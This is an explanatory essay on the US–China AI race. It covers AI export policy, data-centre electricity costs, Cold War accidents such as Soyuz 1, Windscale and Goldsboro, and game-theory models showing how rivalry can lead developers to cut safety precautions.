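Both powers want other countries to use their AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. Three days later, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and promised to help developing countries build up their own AI.

This competition has already changed American policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Microsoft warned that those countries would turn to Chinese suppliers, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May. The Chinese alternative gave customers abroad more bargaining power, though without the rivalry the US might not have set limits in the first place.

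Open-weight models are probably more useful to poor countries than these diplomatic offers. A university or company can run them without sending data abroad, and adapt them to local languages. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, adapts them to languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Burmese. It built its earlier models on open ones from Google and Meta, then released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025. It could have done much of this work without China, but Qwen gave it another model to choose from. Microsoft has estimated that people in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere.

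The largest American offers have gone to rich partners. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for an enormous AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Cold War aid also favoured useful allies, but it included a lot of money for poor countries. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled 83% of programmes at USAID, the main American aid agency. About 600 million Africans have no electricity, and they will need it before cheaper AI can help them much.

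### What the public pays

AI data centres use a lot of electricity, and other customers can end up paying for part of it. PJM runs the power grid for about 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. It holds auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available in a later year. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the total cost. That is almost $140 for each person in the region, though businesses pay some of it.

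Data centres don't always make electricity more expensive. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases, because utilities could spread the cost of their power lines over more sales. The effect probably depends on whether a region has spare power stations and lines, which PJM was running short of.

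American states also give data centres tax breaks. Virginia's sales tax exemption cost it about $928 million in fiscal 2023, before much of the recent boom. The states are competing mostly with one another for investment. The companies would also be building data centres to compete with one another if China had no AI industry. But the Trump administration cites the race with China when it speeds up data centre permits, so the rivalry makes it harder for residents to object.

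Some Chinese provinces have cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. These chips use more power than Nvidia's for the same work, so the subsidy is a fairly direct cost of the rivalry.

Limits on trade are another drawback. In December 2024 the United States tightened its chip controls, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics, optics and batteries. China suspended the ban in November 2025, but until then American manufacturers had to find other suppliers or pay more.

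Restrictions on scientists may do more harm in the long run. In July 2026 the House passed a defence bill that would keep certain foreign nationals out of non-public areas of Energy Department laboratories. AIP reports that foreign students also face new limits on how long they can stay in the United States. Some restrictions are reasonable, since spies target research. But the think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Some of these measures are likely to reduce the number of scientists in the country, which the government tried to increase after Sputnik.

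### Private money and who gains

In the 1960s the American government paid for most of the country's research. Today companies pay for most AI development. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, much of it for AI. The total was more than 40 times the NSF's budget.

A large advantage of private financing for the public is that investors bear most of the losses if the spending turns out to be a mistake. Taxpayers paid for the Moon programme whether or not it produced anything useful. But a company that pays for research has a reason to keep the results secret and charge for them. A government can require scientists to publish, or make an invention free to use, as the United States did with the civilian GPS signal. It has no such right over a model that a company trained with its own money.

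Companies may still fail to keep most of the gains. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Consumers received most of the rest, because competitors copied the innovations and prices fell. Open-weight models are having a similar effect on AI, which supports Dean Baker's argument that Chinese competition will limit American companies' profits. However, Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century and many industries. Nvidia's chips currently sell for several times what they cost to make, and few companies can offer a substitute. Export controls help protect those profits by stopping Chinese chip-makers from buying the best equipment, but they also reduce Nvidia's sales in China.

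The public can also benefit through government ownership of companies. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of support for the chip-maker Intel, most of it from the CHIPS and Science Act, into about a tenth of the company's shares. Taxpayers will gain if Intel does well, which an ordinary grant would not have allowed. But the government now has a financial interest in a company it regulates.

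### Does the best model matter most?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a great power gains most from a new technology by using it widely, even if another country invents it or makes the best version. His examples are general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use. Germany and the United States both led in electrical invention in the late nineteenth century, but American industry spread electric power more widely, partly because the country trained so many ordinary engineers. The gains took decades to arrive. At first, factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. Productivity rose much more after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

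If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months over China will matter less to most people than whether hospitals, schools and small businesses learn to use AI well. Using it well depends on training, good data and changes in how people work. The contest would also be less like a race, because an American hospital loses nothing when a Chinese one uses AI to diagnose cancer earlier.

China's AI Plus plan puts more emphasis on adoption, though Ding has found that China has often been slower to spread new technologies than to invent them. American companies adopt AI quickly, but the White House budget request would close the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million network of centres that help small and medium-sized manufacturers improve their technology and production. The request would also give NIST $17 million more for AI, mostly to test advanced models and promote American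 AI abroad.

The main objection is that AI may not behave like electricity, because AI already helps to develop new AI. If this makes progress much faster, a small lead could grow until the country with the best model also had the best medicines, factories and weapons. The large gaps between models on scientific tests also suggest that some valuable work needs the strongest model available. Even then, most people would benefit only after someone had turned the discoveries into products and services they could afford.

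## Did Cold War competition make dangerous technology less safe?

Cold War competition made some dangerous technology less safe. In 1967 Soviet officials launched a cosmonaut in a type of spacecraft that had never completed a successful test flight, partly because the United States was ahead. The US Air Force flew hydrogen bombs over American towns because it feared a surprise attack. But investigators also found causes that had little to do with the rivalry. The secrecy around nuclear weapons probably harmed the public more than the hurry to build them.

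### Deadlines on the launch pad

In 1960 the Soviet Union's only long-range missile was the R-7, a poor weapon because crews needed hours to prepare it. Air & Space Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* describes its replacement, the R-16, as an answer to the American Atlas missile. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted to launch the first R-16 before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November.

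On 23 October engineers found faults after they had fueled the missile. Draining it would have taken weeks, so they made the repairs with the fuel on board. The launch was delayed again the next day, and Nedelin, apparently under pressure from Moscow, drove to the pad to find out why, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. Technicians then reset a device that controlled the order of the launch steps. This started the second-stage engine, which burned through the fuel tank below it. Nearly 100 people died, including Nedelin.

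The rivalry made the missile urgent, but it did not require a launch that month. The rocket designer Boris Chertok, whom the magazine cites, recalled that the R-16 was ahead of schedule. Soviet leaders had set the deadline themselves, for an anniversary. Many of those killed also did not need to be near the fuelled missile.

Soyuz 1 had a clearer link to the American lead. In The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, the historian Asif Siddiqi recounts that no cosmonaut had flown for two years, while NASA had completed ten Gemini missions. The Soviets responded with the new Soyuz spacecraft, which engineers tried to test three times without a crew. The first spacecraft failed during its return, an explosion destroyed the launch pad of the second, and the third sank to the bottom of a lake with a hole in its heat shield.

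Officials skipped the obvious next step, another test without a crew, and approved a double launch in which two crewed spacecraft would dock and two cosmonauts would climb from one to the other. Nine days before the first launch, engineers reported at least 101 faults in the two spacecraft. Vladimir Komarov took off alone on 23 April 1967. One solar panel failed to open, so controllers cancelled the second launch and told Komarov to come back early. The main parachute then jammed in its container, the reserve tangled, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres per hour.

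Siddiqi blames the pressure to end the two-year gap, the approaching anniversaries and managers who overruled objections. At least three senior people had objected to the launch, but none of them had worried about the parachute, which had worked in at least four drop tests. Vasily Mishin, who led the design bureau and had a reputation to protect, later denied that deadlines had caused mistakes.

The parachute fault is the best evidence that haste killed Komarov. The official inquiry found that cabin pressure had squeezed the parachute container, while according to an unofficial account, the cause was a sticky coating inside it. Either way, the second spacecraft probably had the same fault, so another uncrewed test flight would probably have revealed it.

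The American programme had lost three astronauts three months earlier. On 27 January 1967 the crew of Apollo 1 were rehearsing a launch in a sealed cabin full of pure oxygen, in which many materials burn fiercely. A fire started, probably in the wiring, and the hatch took more than a minute to open.

Investigators did not find that anyone had knowingly accepted the danger of the Apollo 1 test to save time. The US Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) describes the test as "extremely hazardous" but adds that neither NASA nor its contractor had recognised this. "It was our blind spot," a NASA engineer said, according to Time. NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier spacecraft because it made them lighter and simpler, and none had caught fire.

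The programme was also under schedule pressure. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* recounts that a review before the fire had found the spacecraft behind schedule and with serious technical problems. The hurry may have led to careless wiring, but a slower programme that overlooked the same danger could have had the same fire.

### The Windscale fire

Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to make plutonium for its first atomic bomb. The project was rushed from the start. In 1950 the fins of the fuel cartridges needed trimming, and staff did it on site because the timetable left no time to send the cartridges back to the factory, according to Lowry (2017).

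A greater strain came after the United States tested a very powerful hydrogen bomb in March 1954. Britain was competing with the Soviet Union, but its leaders also wanted their own hydrogen bomb to persuade the Americans to share nuclear secrets again. They wanted to test it before a test ban could stop them. As Sun explains, the bomb required tritium, which the Windscale reactors had not been designed to make. To make it, engineers loaded the reactors with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which burn easily.

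In October 1957 operators heated one reactor to release energy that had built up in its graphite. They had done this several times before, but their instruments did not measure the hottest parts of the reactor. When the temperature seemed to fall, they heated the reactor again and it caught fire. The official inquiry blamed the second heating, along with poor instruments and organisation. Its chairman, William Penney, was hardly independent, because he also directed the laboratory that designed the bombs.

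Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept Penney's report secret for decades, but the authorities did destroy milk from 200 square miles of countryside, as EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation* recounts. A later estimate is that the fire may have caused about 240 cancers, and it could have been worse without the filters on the chimneys. Even in a hurried programme, one senior person could sometimes win an argument for safety. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding the filters when construction was already under way, and colleagues had called them "Cockcroft's Folly".

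### Bombs that were always ready

Early nuclear weapons were fairly safe in storage because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the explosives until they needed the bomb. In the late 1950s the United States introduced sealed-pit weapons, which had the nuclear material and explosives already assembled inside. These suited the Air Force, which expected little warning of a Soviet attack and wanted some bombers ready at all times. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental explosion "negligible".

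Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' safety, were less confident. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes their 1959 study, which described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". They wrote that the weapons could not be absolutely safe and still be useful. This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry erodes safety, because the engineers openly accepted a smaller safety margin in exchange for readiness against a rival.

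In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. As the plane came apart, cords pulled out one bomb's safety pins. Its parachute opened and it went through most of the normal steps toward an explosion, but a switch was still set to "safe". The other bomb fell without a parachute. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts.

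Parker Jones, a Sandia safety official, concluded in 1969 that this type of bomb was not safe enough for bombers on airborne alert, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*. The aircraft was carrying ready-to-use bombs because of the rivalry, although the rivalry did not cause its wing to break. The Air Force had begun removing the cords before the crash, so it was still flying the bombs while fixing one known weakness.

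### Fallout from nuclear tests

Most of the people who died in these accidents worked for the programmes, but open-air nuclear tests harmed many people outside them. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, had shelved a plan to test inside the country, keeping it only for a national emergency. In *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy*, the economist Keith Meyers (2021) traces the change in policy to the first Soviet bomb test, in 1949, and to the Korean War, which took ships and aircraft that the Americans needed for tests in the Pacific. Testing began in Nevada in January 1951, when a flyer told local people to expect no danger outside the range.

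Winds carried the radioactive debris across the country, and rain brought it down on pastures. Cows ate the grass, and children drank milk containing iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland.

Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) explain in American Scientist (2006) how the institute estimated the harm. It used old measurements to work out how much iodine had fallen on each county, then calculated thyroid doses from people's ages and the milk they drank. It multiplied those doses by the cancer risk that researchers had found in people exposed to other radiation. It estimated about 49,000 extra thyroid cancers, compared with some 400,000 that the same people would have had anyway.

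Meyers used death records instead of known radiation risks, comparing death rates in counties before and after their first heavy fallout with those in counties that had not yet had any. Weather largely determined where the fallout landed, so a county's exposure should have had little to do with how healthy it already was. After the first heavy fallout, annual deaths rose by about 0.29 per 1,000 people. Deaths from car accidents, which radiation should not affect, did not clearly rise.

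The table compares the main American estimates. One is from IEER, a campaigning research institute, which added doses from swallowed or inhaled material to the government's figures.

| Estimate | Extra cancers | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| American Scientist: thyroid cancer, Nevada tests | 49,000 (11,300–212,000) | Under 10% of cases |
| American Scientist: cancers from external radiation, all tests | 22,000 | 11,000 |
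| IEER: all cancers, all tests | 80,000 | 17,000 |
| Meyers: first heavy fallout, Nevada tests | Not estimated | 359,600, including 80,900 from cancer |
| Meyers: fallout over time, Nevada tests | Not estimated | 90,700–279,900, including 21,100–58,400 from cancer |

If Meyers's highest estimates are right, testing killed three to four times as many Americans as the Korean and Vietnam wars together. There are good reasons to doubt these estimates. In Meyers's data, deaths peak four or five years after the fallout, but among people exposed to the atomic bombs in Japan, most kinds of radiation-related cancer took longer to appear. More than three-quarters of the extra deaths in the largest estimate were not from cancer, and it is unclear how such low doses could have caused them. Meyers also assumes that most people died in the county where they were exposed. His 2017 draft gave a figure of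 up to 690,000 deaths, according to Newser's *Researcher* (2017), so the estimates depend heavily on the method. However, the effect remained after controlling for weather and the age of the population.

The NCI's thyroid estimate is also uncertain, since its upper limit is almost 19 times its lower one. CancerNetwork reports that a 1993 study of children near the test site linked fallout to thyroid tumours in general, but the link with thyroid cancer alone was not statistically significant. Nevada Policy, a think tank, reports that two federal science panels found little evidence of widespread thyroid cancers from the tests. But a 12% increase, spread across the country and several decades, would be hard to detect even if real. The NCI's approach is the safer guide, and together with IEER's additions it suggests that fallout killed around 15,000 Americans.

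Nuclear testing did much more harm in a few places than national totals indicate. In the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested its largest bombs, about 14,000 people could expect 219 thyroid cancers on top of the 126 that would normally occur. Children in villages 110 kilometres from the first Soviet test received an average thyroid radiation dose about 18 times that of schoolchildren researchers followed in southwestern Utah.

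The arms race did not require these exposures. The United States carried out a contained underground test in 1957. After the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ended open-air testing by treaty in 1963, all three continued to develop weapons with underground tests.

### Good management or luck?

No nuclear weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compares two theories to examine whether this is due to good management or luck.

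Researchers such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, developed high-reliability theory. They found that organisations can do dangerous work very safely if leaders put safety first, backups cover failures, staff train constantly and everyone learns from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and whose processes move too fast to stop. Backups can make such systems more dangerous by adding complexity.

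Nuclear weapons looked like a favourable test of the first theory, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. If the theory were right, Sagan should have found few serious close calls, each followed by prompt corrections. Perrow's theory predicted many close calls, some of them caused by safety measures, and organisations that failed to learn from them.

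Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. Three days later, radar operators reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida because someone had been running a training tape of an attack just as a satellite came into view.

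The Air Force also rushed its first Minuteman missiles into service during the crisis, and Sagan found evidence that officers had improvised a way to launch them without the usual second control centre.

Sagan's best example of a dangerous backup is the crash near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. American bombers circled over a radar station there so that, if it lost contact, their crews could tell headquarters whether it had been attacked or had broken down. One bomber caught fire and crashed with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives detonated and scattered plutonium over the ice. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed the station and been mistaken for the Soviet attack the bomber was there to detect.

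La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that high-reliability researchers had never claimed that organisations could eliminate accidents. A close call can also be read as a success, since a person or device prevented something worse. The Air Force's later actions are better evidence, and they show that it learned slowly. It ended routine airborne-alert flights with nuclear weapons after Thule, but it had continued them for seven years after Goldsboro and for two years after another bomber dropped hydrogen bombs on Spain.

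The lack of any accidental nuclear explosion doesn't show that the risk was tiny. The Pentagon has listed 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5% chance of none. Some of these weapons also lacked their nuclear core at the time, so the record is even weaker evidence about the others.

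Both theories are about organisations in general, not rivals in particular. The rivalry mattered because it made the armed forces prepare to launch within minutes, which left them less time to notice a mistake.

### How the programmes became safer

Both space programmes paused crewed flights after their disasters. NASA flew no astronauts for about 20 months after the Apollo fire. It replaced many flammable materials, added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad and designed a hatch that opened in seconds. Astronauts still reached the Moon five months before President Kennedy's deadline. The Soviet Union stopped crewed Soyuz flights for 18 months and redesigned the parachute container. The race therefore did not prevent either side from pausing to improve safety, but both did so only after people had died.

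NASA still took risks after the pause. In December 1968 it sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V, a rocket that had serious engine trouble on its previous flight. NASA changed the mission plan mainly because the lunar lander was late, but it also feared that cosmonauts would fly around the Moon first.

American weapons became safer too. Engineers developed coded locks, called permissive action links, and devices that complete the arming of a missile's warhead only after they sense a launch. The armed forces adopted a rule that nobody could handle a weapon alone. National Security Archive (2022) describes these measures, drawing on a long history by William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official. The locks were originally meant to prevent unauthorised use of American weapons in allied countries. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described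 them in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, since each side had an interest in the safety of the other's weapons.

Other dangers remained for years. A bomb is "one-point safe" if an accidental blast at one point in its explosives can't start a nuclear explosion. Some American designs did not meet this standard, according to Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013). In 1974 a Sandia vice president warned that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft had safety problems and needed to be modified or retired. Stevens recalled that officials mostly delayed. When Sandia staff showed them burned and crushed weapon parts, some took it as an attack on their management and became furious.

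The case of a short-range missile carried by B-52s suggests that outside scrutiny eventually helped improve safety. Senior officials avoided questions about the safety of its warhead until a senator took an interest and the Washington Post reported the problem. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned the missile from bombers on peacetime alert. By then the Soviet threat was also fading, so there was less reason to keep the missile on alert.

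### Would the accidents have happened anyway?

We cannot compare these accident rates with those of similar nuclear weapons programmes that had no rival, because every country that built nuclear weapons feared an enemy. But the rivalry clearly affected the number of weapons. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in the 1960s. Even if each warhead had been as safe as one in a small arsenal, having so many would have created far more chances for an accident.

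Spaceflight allows a rough comparison. From 1961 to 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union launched 37 crewed capsules. One of these flights killed its crew, and a fire on the ground killed an Apollo crew. NASA's space shuttles later flew 135 missions and lost two crews. The shuttle had a lower fatal accident rate, but one more accident would change the comparison a lot, and its engineers could learn from the earlier flights. The shuttle programme also faced schedule pressure, although NASA was trying to keep to a busy timetable rather than to be first. Under that pressure, managers launched *Challenger* in 1986 despite engineers' warnings.

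Nuclear power also shows that people can hide or ignore problems without a race. In 1977 an American power station had a valve failure much like the one that led to the Three Mile Island accident two years later, but nobody properly warned the Three Mile Island operators. Soviet engineers knew that inserting the control rods in a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly raise its power, but the operators on duty during the 1986 accident did not. This secrecy was partly a habit of the Soviet system and might have existed without an American rival.

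### Was secrecy worse than speed?

Haste probably explains more of the deaths among workers and crews than secrecy does, but secrecy explains much of the harm from fallout. A girl born in St George, Utah, in 1951 who drank ordinary cow's milk received a thyroid dose of about 0.3 gray, a unit of absorbed radiation, according to American Scientist. Without milk, the dose would have been about 0.04 gray. The iodine-131 in milk loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so powdered milk stored for eight weeks would have lost over 99% of it. A public warning and a supply of stored milk could have prevented much of the thyroid harm without delaying any tests. British authorities took contaminated milk off the market within days of the Windscale fire, while the Atomic Energy Commission was still telling Americans near the test site that they were safe.

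Secrecy between the rivals may have mattered less than people sometimes suppose. In 1961 a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in a chamber with oxygen-rich air, and the Soviet Union hid the accident until the 1980s. News of it might have saved the Apollo 1 crew, as some writers have suggested, but American researchers had already had similar fires in their own test chambers, and NASA did not act on them.

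Sandia warned in a 1959 study that the public reaction to an accidental nuclear explosion could lead to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". Officials who thought the country must not slow down therefore had a reason to hide the dangers from people who might have forced it to.

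## Why would rivals cut safety, and do people in experiments do so?

Each of the Cold War accidents had several causes, so they can't show how much risk rivalry adds by itself. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lets researchers change only how close the rivals are in the race or how much they mind losing, while keeping everything else the same. In these models, well-informed people may knowingly accept a large danger to stay ahead, but a few changes in the assumptions would make them hold back. There is much less evidence of how real people behave in such races.

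### How a small lead creates a large risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster that harms every team.

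A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard has two options:

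- It can overtake, with safety just below s − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of about s − Δ, so this option is worth about s − Δ.
- It can stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the laggard values that success at 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e).

The laggard stays behind if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it sets s to Δ/e, or to complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

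With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. In the second case, the laggard's expected payoff from staying behind is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it the same payoff. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the laggard could win with a safety level of almost 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with 0.35 for staying behind. The leader therefore can't be more careful without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it.

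Both teams in this example know the danger. The leader would prefer to be safer, but it takes the risk because of what the laggard would do otherwise. Nobody can measure a real company's lead or enmity on these scales, so the percentages are not forecasts.

### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's skill at random from a range. The table applies their formulas to a range of 0 to 2, so skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

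| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, because the top two are then more likely to be close in skill. The exception is when skills vary widely and each team knows only its own skill level. The winner of a large field is then probably a very skilled team, which had little reason to cut its precautions.

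Information is dangerous in this model because it lets teams see when cutting safety would help them win. A team that doesn't know its own skill can't tell whether a small cut would change the result. Once everyone knows that two teams are almost level, both have a strong reason to cut safety. AI developers publish test scores for the models they release, so they know a good deal about each other's position, though less about unreleased models.

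We can also use the formulas to estimate how much danger a foreign rival adds. Suppose three American companies would race even if China built no AI. With enmity of 1 and full information, their chance of disaster is 53%, and adding a Chinese team raises it to 61%. Most of the danger would then exist without China. But if the three American companies began with an enmity of only 0.5, and China's entry raised everyone's to 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 32% to 61%. The model gives all teams the same enmity, so it can't describe American companies that fear only the Chinese one. Still, it suggests that a foreign rival could do more harm by making defeat seem intolerable than by adding one more competitor.

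Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They similarly find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though they should expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

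Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers improve welfare in some circumstances. This complicates the claim that rivalry benefits the public, because competition between many firms has also made AI cheap.

### When luck matters

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the weaker state win sometimes. If one state's performance is ahead by g, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × g)), where m is the race's decisiveness. When g is 0.1, that chance is 52% if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50. As m becomes very large, the leader's safety level approaches Armstrong's Δ/e.

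More decisive races are usually more dangerous. If a small advantage barely changes who wins, a state gains little by taking risks to get it. The role of luck also changes the effect of knowing a rival's capability. In the main example, this knowledge makes the race riskier only when m is above about 6. Below that, it makes the race safer, mainly because weak states no longer gamble in the hope that the rival is weak too.

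They also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster before the winner finishes. This makes both states less careful, because each state's caution removes only part of the danger. AI development probably resembles this kind of race, since companies test and use powerful models long before anyone has won.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with a Cold War example. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He wanted to make the United States give up, but American officials believed they were behind and hurried to build missiles. By 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The American response fits the model, in which a state takes more risks when it thinks it is weak but has limited information about its rival. However, the example is mostly about how many missiles the Americans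 built, and provides little evidence of how carefully they built them.

The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations made this look very unlikely, but some physicists remained worried until the first test, in July 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the Americans' haste partly to fear of a German bomb. But the programme kept its pace after Germany surrendered, two months before the test, so that fear can't explain why the Americans went ahead.

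### Can safety research make a race more dangerous?

In both models, the danger of the technology is fixed and teams choose only how careful to be. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) asked what happens when researchers make the technology itself safer. In their model, two states gradually learn about a powerful technology. At any time, each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

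Making the most powerful version safer reduces the danger of each use but also makes states more willing to use it, an effect known as risk compensation. In an example with low enmity and one state ahead, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above 17%, the laggard may wait. Above 20%, the leader may also wait, and if the laggard catches up, both may use only the weaker version. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

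This doesn't mean that safety research is generally harmful. If states are already using the most powerful version of a technology at every stage, making it safer can only help. Bitter rivals are more likely to do this than mild ones. The research is more likely to backfire with technology that states have so far been afraid to use. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which governments might deploy after partial safety improvements.

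Their other main result is that a larger lead doesn't always allow more safety, as it does in Armstrong's model. The most dangerous rival can be one that is behind but still has a chance of winning if it takes risks. It may deploy a technology it barely understands, and the leader may then hurry to finish first. A rival that caught up could get the same performance from a version it understood better, and one that fell much further behind would probably give up.

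This is a problem for the argument that the United States can make the race safer by widening its lead, as CNAS proposes. A moderate increase in the lead could turn a cautious Chinese developer into a desperate one. Whether that happens depends on enmity and on how well China could do with less advanced AI, and nobody has measured either. In this model, lowering enmity never raises the risk, so it is a safer aim than any particular size of lead.

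### When restraint pays

People who think a pause is impossible often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. RAND, an American research institute, modelled the race this way in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) and concluded that incentives would probably keep favouring acceleration.

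*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that the game changes if a catastrophe is bad enough. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause on the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win, but is less likely to.

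The table gives one state's payoffs when the states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. Each state has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice. If only one races, its chance rises to 82% in the paper's main example. A safe victory is worth 1, and the harm from a catastrophe is measured in the same units.

| Choices | Catastrophe costs 1 | Catastrophe costs 3 | Catastrophe costs 10 |
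|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| This state pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When the loss from a catastrophe is set at 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). Both therefore race and get 0.28, though each would get 0.50 if both paused.

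When the loss from a catastrophe is 3, each state does best by copying the other, as in the stag hunt that Babic and Wong describe. When the loss is 10, a state does best by pausing even if its rival races. Racing too would improve its chance of winning, but also make a catastrophe slightly more likely.

The game changes when the cost reaches about 1.6, and again at about 8.9. Three things move these thresholds:

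- *The cost of losing.* If the loser still gets 30% of the value of victory, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.
- *Luck.* If the paper's measure of uncertainty doubles, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing no longer improves a state's chances as much.
- *The risk from racing.* If racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, the cost has to reach 2.9 before a joint pause is stable.

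An unequal race is harder to stop. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and a catastrophe means a loss of 2. The leader then prefers to pause whatever the laggard does. But the laggard still prefers to race, since it would probably lose if it paused. Stafford and colleagues describe the same dangerous laggard.

The algebra is sound, but a "pause" in this model is weaker than the moratorium in the paper's title, because one of the two pausing states still builds superintelligence and wins the race, with complete safety. In reality, nobody knows whether a pause of any length would make superintelligence completely safe, and a state that stopped permanently would give up both the prize and the risk.

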